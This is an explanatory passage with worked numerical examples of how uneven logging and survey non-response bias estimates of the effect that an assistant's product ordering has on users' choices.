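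Such differences cause errors even when the log captures the same share of choices under both orders. Suppose half of an assistant's users have recently visited a shop, and the log captures 12% of their choices and 27% of other users' choices. Putting a product first raises its share by 20 points among the other users and has no effect on recent visitors, so the true average effect is 10 points. The effect in the log is ½ × 27% × 20 = 2.7 points, and dividing that by the average logging rate of 19.5% gives about 14 points. If only recent visitors responded to order, by the same 20 points, this correction would give about 6 points, although the true average would still be 10.

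The experimenter can avoid this by recording choices in a way that doesn't depend on the assistant's links, such as sending everyone the same follow-up question. The main problem is then that some people won't reply. Suppose 90% of each group reply, and among them 62% chose A when it came first and 44% when it came second. If none of the users who didn't reply in the first group chose A and all of those in the second did, the true effect would be about 6 points. If the reverse were true, it would be about 26 points. Phoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply would narrow that range.
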